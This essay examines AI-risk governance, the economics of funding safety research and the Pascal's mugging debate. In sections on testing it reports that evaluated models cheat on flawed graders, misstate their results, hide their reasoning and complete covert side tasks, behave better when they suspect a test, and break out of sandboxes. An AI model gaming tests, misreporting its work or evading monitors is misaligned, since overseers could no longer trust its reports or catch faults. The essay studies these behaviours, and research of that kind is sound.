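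The council argued for waiting partly because it agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. The cover letter describes AI with broad, human-level intelligence as "very unlikely" in the next 20 years, or by 2036. Yet the council also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Someone who accepts both has to expect most of that chance to fall in the four years after 2036. The council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, but that uncertainty is a poor reason to be confident that human-level AI is far off.

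The council's other, better argument was that the right policies for the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. If so, officials don't yet need to decide whether they are. But the argument holds only until the right policies for the two cases diverge, so somebody has to notice when that happens.

In an interview with Wired, President Obama was relaxed about the risks of advanced AI. He suggested watching for benchmarks of general intelligence, so that later generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out". Researchers had told the White House that one such benchmark might be a single method that could do work previously requiring separate methods. That sign appeared within ten years, since language models now translate, write programs and prove theorems, but no one has learned from it how to control what comes next. Irving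 (2026) is much more pessimistic than Obama was, warning in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that the answers will not come until it's too late.

Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to the report's comparison of AI's promise with that of mobile computing, and suspected that its writers knew better but didn't want to alarm the public. That suspicion is a guess about motives, and the council's reasoning can be judged without it. The main weakness of that reasoning was that it relied on advanced AI being far off and didn't plan for an early arrival.

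### Testing, and reviewing the evidence

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 wasn't addressed to any particular institution, so governments had to decide what would count as an answer.

Six months later, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test such models. Governments now had staff who could examine a system directly, whereas the panels of 2009 and 2016 could only offer opinions about systems that didn't exist yet. It's hard to tell how much of this was due to the statement, because ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject.

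The institutes depended largely on companies for access and had no power to stop a release. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may have failed to bring it out. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes, which became the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States.

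The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which reviews existing research and leaves policy to governments. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs the report, and its first full edition came out in January 2025. The AAAI panel had reported overall scepticism about loss of control, but Bengio's team found experts divided. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. This finding is more useful to a government because it shows that confidence in either direction is a minority position, or at least contested. The team also described an "evidence dilemma", the problem of acting before the evidence is in.

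In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts with a similar task and a wider membership. The panel is to publish an annual assessment of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without prescribing policy. Both bodies are therefore part of the research response, even though governments set them up. Their members can tell governments that a danger is credible but can't require anyone to test for it.

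### Washington drops a review and brings it back

President Trump made the clearest reversal. In January 2025 he revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Seventeen months later, in June 2026, he signed his own order on early access to such models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* points out that both orders rest on the idea that the government should be able to see powerful models before the public does.

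The change followed new evidence of a present danger. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, traces the process to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had formidable hacking abilities. The administration had begun by removing reporting requirements, but in June it also took the drastic step of imposing binding export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access.

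A May draft of the access order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners. Trump delayed signing after the industry objected, and the final version allows up to 30 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, some industry officials had pushed for 14. In August, the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for developers but didn't publish it, so outsiders can't judge whether the tests would catch a model that was hard to control.

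On 29 September the administration and the leading AI companies signed an accord on safety controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes voluntary standards, independent audits and a planned ten-person board to oversee AI safety. In December, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives the dates.

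| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place; aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The AAAI panel had a similar aim in 2009 when it asked for research on ways to verify the behaviour of complex systems and "minimize unexpected outcomes". The companies are now promising these controls while the underlying science is still incomplete.

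The promise's value depends on who can enforce it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for federal legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies will hire the auditors themselves. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but the law requires those audits and punishes false ones. A discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, *The Great American AI Act*, which is not legally binding either, refers to weighing a model's benefits against its "catastrophic risks".

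These events partly vindicate the council's 2016 argument, because near-term and long-term concerns led to some of the same policies. Officials who cared only about cyberattacks had good reason to want early access to Mythos, and that access also helps anyone worried about loss of control. The two concerns lead to different policies on calls to slow automated AI research, since better defences might be enough against hackers but not against a system that nobody can control. The administration has responded to those calls by refusing to pause.

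### The essay in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people didn't intend and might even threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative. jacquesthibs also cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

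The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay that gives no probability of catastrophe. Qing Yuan spends more time on forged recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. The essay's case for international action is that AI risks spread quickly across borders and no country can contain them alone, which would be true even if extinction were very unlikely.

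Other Chinese publications had already discussed the risk of losing control of AI. In a July commentary on the Hugging Face break-in, published on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan cited both Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control and LeCun's view that such fears are projections of human behaviour. Zhong Yan concluded that more and more people regard the risk as real rather than science fiction. In an interview in Zhang (张, 2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"), Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, said that China's official safety framework of September 2026 explicitly names loss of control.

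*携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Building a fair and reasonable global AI governance system together") (2026), a follow-up on *Qiushi*'s website (求是网), recommends measures including safety testing, emergency response, red lines that nobody may cross, and research on identifying risks and tracing flaws. It doesn't specify where the red lines should be or who would enforce them. It also advises countries to build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive matters, such as disaster relief and public health monitoring. That may be realistic diplomacy, but it would delay cooperation on the gravest danger, which is risky if AI advances quickly.

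Neither *Qiushi* nor the White House supports slowing AI down. Zhong Yan wrote that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer to the risk, and urged governments to speed up regulation while development continues. Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the essay appeared, and said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short official record of the meeting adds little detail, so it isn't clear whether the guardrails will involve joint research, testing or binding rules.

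## When research into an unlikely disaster is worth its cost

Governments have been more willing to fund research and tests than to slow AI down. Simple arithmetic shows when it makes sense to fund a study of a danger and do nothing else about it yet.

### The surveyor's fee

Suppose the homeowner with the cracked wall thinks there is a 1% chance that the house will collapse, which would cost 1,000 units. A unit might be a thousand dollars for a house or a billion for a country. Strengthening the foundations would cost 20 units and would certainly prevent the collapse. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 units, so the owner should not spend 20 to avoid it.

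The break-even probability is the probability of disaster above which a precaution is worth its cost. If the precaution prevents the whole loss, the break-even probability is the cost divided by the loss, which here is 20 / 1,000, or 2%. If it prevented only half the loss, the break-even probability would double to 4%.

Now suppose a surveyor can find out for certain whether the house will fall. There is a 1% chance that it will, in which case the owner pays 20 for the foundations. Otherwise the owner pays nothing. The expected cost drops from 10 to 0.01 × 20, or 0.2. The difference of 9.8 is the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after learning something rather than before. The owner should pay any fee below 9.8 for the survey, even though the foundations aren't worth 20 without it.

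Real surveyors make mistakes. One might detect 60% of the houses that will fall and raise a false alarm about 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 houses like this one, 100 will fall, and the surveyor will catch 60 of them but also raise an alarm about 495 of the 9,900 sound houses. An alarm therefore means a 60 in 555 chance of collapse, or 10.8%. That is well above 2%, so the owner should pay for the foundations. Including unnecessary work and missed collapses, the expected cost is 5.1, which makes the survey worth about 4.9.

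If the false alarm rate is 50%, the surveyor raises 4,950 false alarms along with the 60 correct ones, so an alarm means only a 1.2% chance of collapse. The owner should leave the foundations alone whatever the surveyor reports, which makes the survey worth nothing.

| Dangers detected | False alarms | Chance of collapse after an alarm | Chance after an all-clear | Value of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
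| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 9.8 |
| 60% | 5% | 10.8% | 0.4% | 4.9 |
| 60% | 50% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0 |

A bad survey can also do harm if people trust it. An owner who paid for new foundations whenever the last surveyor raised an alarm would have an expected cost of 14, compared with 10 for an owner who never called a surveyor.

### What a sceptic and a pessimist would pay

The value of a study also depends on what people believe beforehand. The next table uses the same loss and precaution but varies the owner's credence. The last column is for the surveyor with 60% detection and 5% false alarms.

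| Credence in collapse | Best choice without a survey | Value of a perfect survey | Value of the imperfect survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Do nothing | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1% | Do nothing | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 2% | Either | 19.6 | 10.8 |
| 10% | Fix the foundations | 18.0 | 0 |
| 50% | Fix the foundations | 10.0 | 0 |

Information is worth most to people near the break-even probability, because they are the least sure what to do. The sceptic at 0.1% shouldn't pay for the imperfect survey, since even an alarm would leave the chance of collapse below 2%. The pessimist at 10% shouldn't pay for it either, because the surveyor misses 40% of the houses that will fall. An all-clear would only lower the pessimist's estimate to 4.5%, and the foundations would still be worth fixing. A surveyor with the same false alarm rate would have to detect more than about 83% of the houses that will fall before an all-clear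 could justify skipping the repair.

Yoshua Bengio has this kind of reassurance in mind in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* when he writes that risks such as extinction need special attention "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". He wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. By the arithmetic above, a study that could provide such evidence must be much more sensitive than one meant to alert people who aren't yet worried.

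The table only covers research into whether the danger is real. Much AI safety research tries to make the danger easier to prevent, which can help the pessimist too. Suppose an engineer learns nothing new about the wall but finds a way to strengthen the foundations for 5 instead of 20. The break-even probability drops to 0.5%. The owner who puts the risk at 1% now pays 5 instead of bearing an expected loss of 10, so the discovery is worth 5 to them. The owner who puts it at 10% pays 5 instead of 20, so it is worth 15 to them.

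These calculations all assume that it makes sense to multiply by the credence, which is harder to defend when the probability is extremely small. For a credence like 1%, they can be used to test the usual objections to research.

### Studying systems that nobody has built

A commenter on Chappell's *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* thought superintelligence couldn't yet be an object of research. On that view, studying it now is like surveying a house before anyone has drawn the plans. If the surveyor is no more likely to raise an alarm about a bad house than about a good one, the survey is worth nothing.

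This objection was much stronger in 2015, when Scott Alexander tried to answer it in *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work*, a post on Slate Star Codex. Alexander was more than 95% confident of each of three claims: that humanity will build human-level AI unless it destroys itself first, that far more capable AI will follow, and that our survival will eventually depend on that AI's goals. But Alexander was only about 50% confident that useful research was already possible, and about as confident that people should start right away. Readers compared such research to Alan Turing trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945, when he might have advised people to lock up their punch cards so German spies couldn't read them.

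Alexander replied that researchers could look for problems that would affect many kinds of mind, and gave three examples. The first was wireheading, in which a system trained by reward tampers with the measure of success instead of doing the work. The second was that an agent that multiplies probabilities by stakes might obey anyone who threatened it with a large enough punishment, however implausible the threat. The third was the "evil genie", which follows an order literally and ignores what the person meant.

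Researchers can now study the first problem experimentally by giving a model a task with a flaw in its grading and counting how often the model exploits the flaw. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran such tasks and found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated on about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Fooling a grader is milder than rewriting one's own reward, but the incentive is the same. Alexander had thought that even human-level systems might not be able to hack their rewards and that the problem could appear suddenly in superhuman ones. Luckily for researchers, a version of it appeared earlier.

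The evil genie analogy has held up less well, because today's models usually understand what people mean but sometimes do something else. In peralice's tests, the numbers Fable 5.2 gave when describing its solutions differed from the ones in its code, which is closer to lying than to misunderstanding. Implausible threats are still mostly a problem for philosophers.

Even a dispute among Alexander's readers has become testable. One argued that an AI confined to answering questions couldn't deceive anybody, because people could read a record of its thoughts. Another replied that human programmers already write malicious code that looks innocent. Neither could run an experiment in 2015. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection.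 This supports the second reader, though the company took it as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

OpenAI gives a similar reason for studying worrying behaviour in current models, which is to learn how it arises and how to reduce it before it has worse consequences in later ones. The lessons may not carry over. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Alexander worried about an extreme case that Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while people can stop it and turns on them once they can't. Research on today's models would probably miss some dangers of this kind. But a survey that misses 40% of dangers can still be very useful, and the objection holds only if research on current models is nearly useless for later ones, which nobody has shown.

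Waiting until advanced AI exists would make research more accurate, but the results might come too late. If half of the risk to the house comes before the surveyor can report, even a perfect survey loses half its value. Bengio points out that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, while laws, regulators and treaties can take decades to set up. Before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, including Bengio, expected abilities like ChatGPT's to be decades away. Researchers have also expected progress too soon. Alexander recalls that those at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began, gave themselves two months to teach computers human language. Alexander took this as a warning that safety problems, too, might need far more time than people allow.

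### Whether the research gets anywhere

Tractability is how much progress people can expect from more work on a problem. Chappell's critic said that most safety research pursues side issues and has no measurable effect on the risk. The critic also said that governments don't understand the technology, so they could regulate it only by banning all AI research, which would be excessive.

The second point is a reason to do the research, because a blanket ban is very expensive and finding out which systems are dangerous could let governments replace it with a cheaper precaution. In the example, a cheaper way to fix the foundations was worth 5 to the owner with a 1% credence, so even a 10% chance that the engineer finds one is worth 0.5. To show that research isn't worthwhile, a critic therefore has to compare its chance of success with its cost, not just list many failed projects.

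The record so far is mixed. After several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic looked into why Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way during one of them. The company couldn't find a single root cause, but it did find that biased reasoning had declined across its production models over time, and it suspects that changes to training are responsible. This is some progress, but until the company can confirm why the bias declined, it can't promise much about future models.

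### When a model suspects a test

AI models may behave differently when they are being tested. Recent models often suspect that they are in a test, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported significant rates of this awareness, which the models didn't always put into words.

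Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the company found signs that the model took the situation for a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the company for not reporting how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is justified, because a study's detection rate falls if the model behaves better in tests than in real use, and the number of false alarms rises if it behaves worse.

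There is evidence of both. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task on which it took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. Telling the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same thing only lowered its rate from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. But if suspicion reduced the imperfect surveyor's detection rate in the same proportion as Fable 5.2's shortcut rate, from 60% to about 12%, the value of the survey would fall from 4.9 to about 0.2.

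Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI. They compared how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially raised its results if the stated purpose was correct and lowered them if it was wrong.

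These results are more consistent than they look, because the line peralice added told the model both that it was being tested and that the test measured behaviour. The second kind of information made a difference at OpenAI. A model can do what its examiners want if it knows what that is, but if it guesses wrong, it may fail a test it would have passed by behaving as it does in ordinary use.

None of this requires malice. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers concluded that an earlier model, which was good at noticing tests, wasn't being malicious, since people also behave better when they think someone is watching. However, *Claude Mythos*, a review of Anthropic's tests of the first Mythos model, argues that a model this capable was bound to look well behaved, because it has every incentive to, and that such tests reveal little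 about how deep the good behaviour goes.

This is a serious problem for the pessimist, because only a study that rarely misses a danger could change their mind. It is less serious for the sceptic, because bad behaviour is still informative even when the model suspects a test, as long as the model hasn't misunderstood what the test was for.

### A crowded field

Alexander complained in 2015 that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much for one fight as humanity had ever spent on AI risk. Spending on AI risk has since grown too much for that complaint to hold, so Chappell's critic would put new money elsewhere.

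The critic is right that additional research is worth less in a crowded field, as the homeowner would find by hiring a second surveyor. Suppose the second surveyor is as good as the first and makes mistakes independently, and the owner fixes the foundations if either raises an alarm. The two surveys together are worth 6.3, so the second adds only 1.4, less than a third of the first survey's value alone. The second survey is still worth something, though, and it does not reduce the value of the first. Whether the next dollar would do more good against harms that AI already causes is a separate question.

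The sum also assumes that the surveyors make independent mistakes. If both overlook the same kind of fault, the second adds nothing. Similarly, a hundred teams whose tests are all recognisable to models could miss a fault that one team with a different method would find. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, observe that test questions written by hand can be narrow, unrepresentative or easy to recognise as tests, and suggest using real conversations alongside them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and real use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Whether the next project is worth funding therefore depends less on how much money is already in the field than on which dangers the existing methods would miss.

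### Whether a finding would change anything

The last objection is that companies will go on as before whatever researchers find. If that is true of everyone who could act, the critic is right that the research isn't worth its cost, because information has no value in this calculation unless it could change a decision.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can delay a valuable product and change the form in which most people get it. In spring 2026, Anthropic held its first Mythos model back from general release because of its hacking abilities. In June the company released two versions of the model's successor, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out*, describes Mythos 5 as a tool for security researchers and Fable 5 as a public version with safeguards against hacking.

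But hacking is a danger customers and governments already understand. It is less clear that a company would hold back a model because of evidence about loss of control. In September, after disclosures about incidents, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.1 as low, up from very low, and released the model anyway. That may have been the right decision, since a risk can rise and still be below the break-even probability. Outsiders can't tell unless they know what rating would have stopped the release.

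Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this criticism of Anthropic's tests for biological weapons risk. In one exercise, experts used Mythos 5.2 on a problem involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model hadn't reached its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have been enough. The homeowner can say before the surveyor arrives that anything above 2% means new foundations, but a company that hasn't set such a figure can decide that any result isn't quite high enough.

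Mowshowitz also disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach the threshold for automating AI research. A few days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that AI was making research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. Both sides had a number but disagreed about whether it called for action.

Governments can also act on what researchers find. Mythos's hacking abilities set off the process that led to Trump's order on early access to new models. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it then paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their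 design. By the start of October it was able to resume most of its testing, so the precaution interrupted some of its work for less than two months.

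## Tiny probabilities and Pascal's mugging

Few people would object if the homeowner with the cracked wall multiplied a loss by a credence of 1%. Doing the same seems much less sensible when the credence is one in a quadrillion and someone else can choose the size of the loss. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and critics of AI safety research have often accused its supporters of reasoning this way.

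### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens that, unless he is paid, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

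The problem arises because such a huge number can be written so briefly. Yudkowsky considered a reasoner that gives short hypotheses a higher probability than long ones, halving the probability for each extra bit of description. Adding an arrow to the threat takes only a few bits but enormously increases the number of victims, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Even if the probability had as many zeros after the decimal point as there are letters in the Bible, the expected loss would still be roughly 3↑↑↑↑3 lives. Yudkowsky wouldn't have paid, but couldn't explain what was wrong with the reasoning, and worried that an AI built to reason this way would pay.

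*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retold the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of that at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times as much, but Pascal thinks he is far less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100. Pascal can keep refusing as long as the probability he assigns to each promise falls faster than the promises grow.

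The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Before naming a reward, he asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Multiplying the reward by its probability gives an expected gain of 100 days, or 99 after subtracting the value of the wallet. Pascal can't find a mistake in the reasoning, so he hands over the wallet.

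A lower credence wouldn't have saved him. If he had said one in 10<sup>100</sup>, the mugger could have promised 10<sup>102</sup> days and reached the same 99. Pascal is vulnerable because he maximises expected value and his utility is unbounded, so there is no limit to how good an outcome can be for him.

People also use the term "Pascal's mugging" more loosely. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) criticizes a "bastardized version" that covers any argument with low odds and huge stakes, and gives AI safety as an example. The criticism is fair, because low odds and huge stakes aren't enough to make something a mugging. A lottery ticket has both, but its expected payout is typically less than its price. In a mugging, the mugger can always increase the promised prize until the expected value favours paying.

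### The charge, and the reply that the chances are ordinary

The critics say that people who work on AI safety give up a certain good for a tiny chance of an astronomical one. Some arguments for the work do have this form. Bostrom has suggested that, because humanity could thrive on Earth for another billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one per cent might be a hundred times as important as saving a million lives. This requires about 10<sup>16</sup> future lives to be at stake, since 10<sup>-8</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> is 100 million. If only today's eight billion people counted, the same reduction would save 80 lives in expectation.

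In *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, Wiblin (2015) answered that most people in the field don't rely on Pascal's mugging arguments. They think they have an ordinary chance of affecting the outcome, like the chance that a vote decides an election or that one more researcher brings forward a cure for malaria.

Wiblin says such a person might believe, for example, that there is a 10% chance of superintelligence within a century and a 30% chance that people can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier. They might also believe that a new team of five would add a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points, to the chance of a solution. The calculation doesn't rely on an astronomical payoff. The team's chance of making the difference is 0.1 × 0.003, or 0.03%, and each member's share is 0.006%, about one in 17,000.

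The field has grown since Wiblin's example, which assumed that five people would increase the world's effort by a fifth, implying a field of about 25 people. If the field is now a hundred times as large and each newcomer adds a hundredth as much, a newcomer's chance falls to about one in 1.7 million. That is still higher than the chance that one vote will decide an election with 100 million voters, commonly estimated at between one in 10 million and one in 100 million.

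One commenter objected that most of the case they had heard for reducing existential risk consisted of Bostrom-style arguments, so the charge of Pascal's mugging was a fair reply to them. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Wiblin's example. Wiblin accepts that someone could find the numbers far too optimistic or think it better to wait. Those objections need evidence, which calling the work a mugging doesn't provide.

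Gregory Lewis, who also works on existential risks, looked at how people treat small probabilities in other fields. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash caused by engine failure. Airliners still have more than one engine, and pilots practise engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. Astronomers search for asteroids large enough to destroy civilisation, although the chance that one hits Earth in a given century is between one in a million and one in 10 million. Lewis concludes that nobody should dismiss a precaution as Pascalian if the chance of the outcome it guards against is one in a million or higher. He leaves open whether different rules apply to chances as small as one in 10<sup>60</sup>.

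These examples show that people don't treat one in a million as zero. They are weaker evidence about large sacrifices at those odds, because a pilot's briefing takes a few minutes and a career takes forty years. But someone who thinks the career isn't worthwhile has to show that it requires too much sacrifice for what it achieves, as with any other project.

Lewis also points out that the size of a probability depends on how finely one divides the activity. By a rough estimate, someone who crosses a road without looking has an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Someone who did this every day for seventy years would have a nearly one-in-five chance of serious injury. A person who followed a rule of ignoring any probability below one in 100,000 would not look on any particular day, and so would never look.

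### Making a difference

Another common reply is that AI safety can't be a Pascal's mugging because p(doom) is high. In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that this reply fails.

Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance he can do this is one in a "bajillion", but he reminds you that the fate of ten bajillion people depends on the coin. When you object that this sounds like a mugging, he replies that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%.

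The stranger's reply is no reason to pay. Hell is likely, but you are extremely unlikely to prevent it, and whether you should hand over the wallet depends only on your chance of preventing it. So a researcher who thinks extinction is 50% likely still has to explain why their own work might prevent it.

Thornley believes that most readers can explain this, since they are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. That is a weak reason, because much the same is true of people who have never influenced a president. A commenter added that safety work can also cause a catastrophe, and that people in the field disagree about which projects make one more likely. The relevant figure is therefore the chance of averting a catastrophe minus the chance of causing one. Someone with a 3 in a million chance of averting one and a 2 in a million chance of causing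 one should count only 1 in a million.

Other readers made two replies. One was that people who cite a high p(doom) are often discussing what the United States or the world should do. A society has a much better chance of averting a catastrophe than any one of its members, and both sides accepted that a high p(doom) is then a reasonable answer to the charge. That answer works for a government deciding whether to fund research, but a student choosing a career still needs Thornley's further step.

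The other reply was that many small contributions can add up. Suppose the stranger could collect a bajillion wallets, each adding a one-in-a-bajillion chance of heads. Everyone goes to heaven if everyone pays, but if they all keep their wallets because each thinks their own contribution is too small to matter, there is a 50% chance that everyone goes to hell.

This works only if the contributions add up. In Thornley's original story they don't, because the stranger is almost certainly lying, and giving a liar more wallets doesn't make him any more able to control the coin. One test is to ask how likely success would be if everyone who could contribute did. One side is certain to win if all its voters turn out, but the original mugger's chance of success stays at one in a bajillion however many wallets he gets. AI safety research is somewhere in between, depending on how much good the whole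 field can do.

### Gowers's sum for a field and for one person

Gowers's calculation gives one possible answer for mathematics. It treats reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point as worth about eight million lives. The table divides the credit equally among 1,000 mathematicians, each working 200 days a year for forty years.

| Contribution | Chance of making the difference | Lives saved in expectation |
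|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 mathematicians | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| One mathematician's career | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| One year of that career | 1 in 40 million | 200 |
| One working day | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |

The field as a whole has a one in 1,000 chance of making a difference. That is well within the range that airlines, insurers and surgeons deal with, so this is not a case of Pascal's mugging, although all this mathematics would still most likely make no difference. One person's chance is right at Lewis's limit, and the chance for a day's work is far below it. But every row of the table describes the same work, so it would be strange to praise the project and call each day of it absurd.

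The important assumption is the tenth of a percentage point. If there is only a 1% chance that mathematics can help at all, every probability and number of lives in the table becomes a hundred times smaller. The field's chance is then one in 100,000, which is still not Pascalian, but each mathematician's is one in 100 million.

### The devil at the deathbed

Such cases are harder to deal with because decision theory has no agreed rule for tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why. Suppose you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, since ten times as much life is worth a 0.1% risk. He then offers 100 years, with a probability 0.1% lower than before, and you accept again. After 50,000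 such trades, you hold a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years with less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and you die that night.

Each trade seemed like an improvement, but the last ticket is plainly worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has to accept one of three unwelcome conclusions:

- **Recklessness:** however good a sure thing is, some arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain is better. This is nearly the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism.
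- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

A theory can be timid by putting an upper limit on value, so that years of life beyond the first ten billion, say, add almost nothing. That would stop the mugger, but Beckstead and Thomas find it hard to accept when the payoff is other people's lives. Imagine a machine that has a 10% chance of being switched on and would then save 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it will malfunction and save only 999. That is clearly better. The next change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number in a malfunction to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1003</sup> people and otherwise saves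 nobody. Someone who still prefers the original machine has to reject at least one of the changes, even though each one makes the machine usually save ten times as many people and, in a rare malfunction, at most one fewer.

### The case for fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts the reckless conclusion. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life, or on research into a form of matter that might, in the distant future, support infinitely many blissful lives. Fanaticism favours funding the research, even though the donation has perhaps one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of making it succeed.

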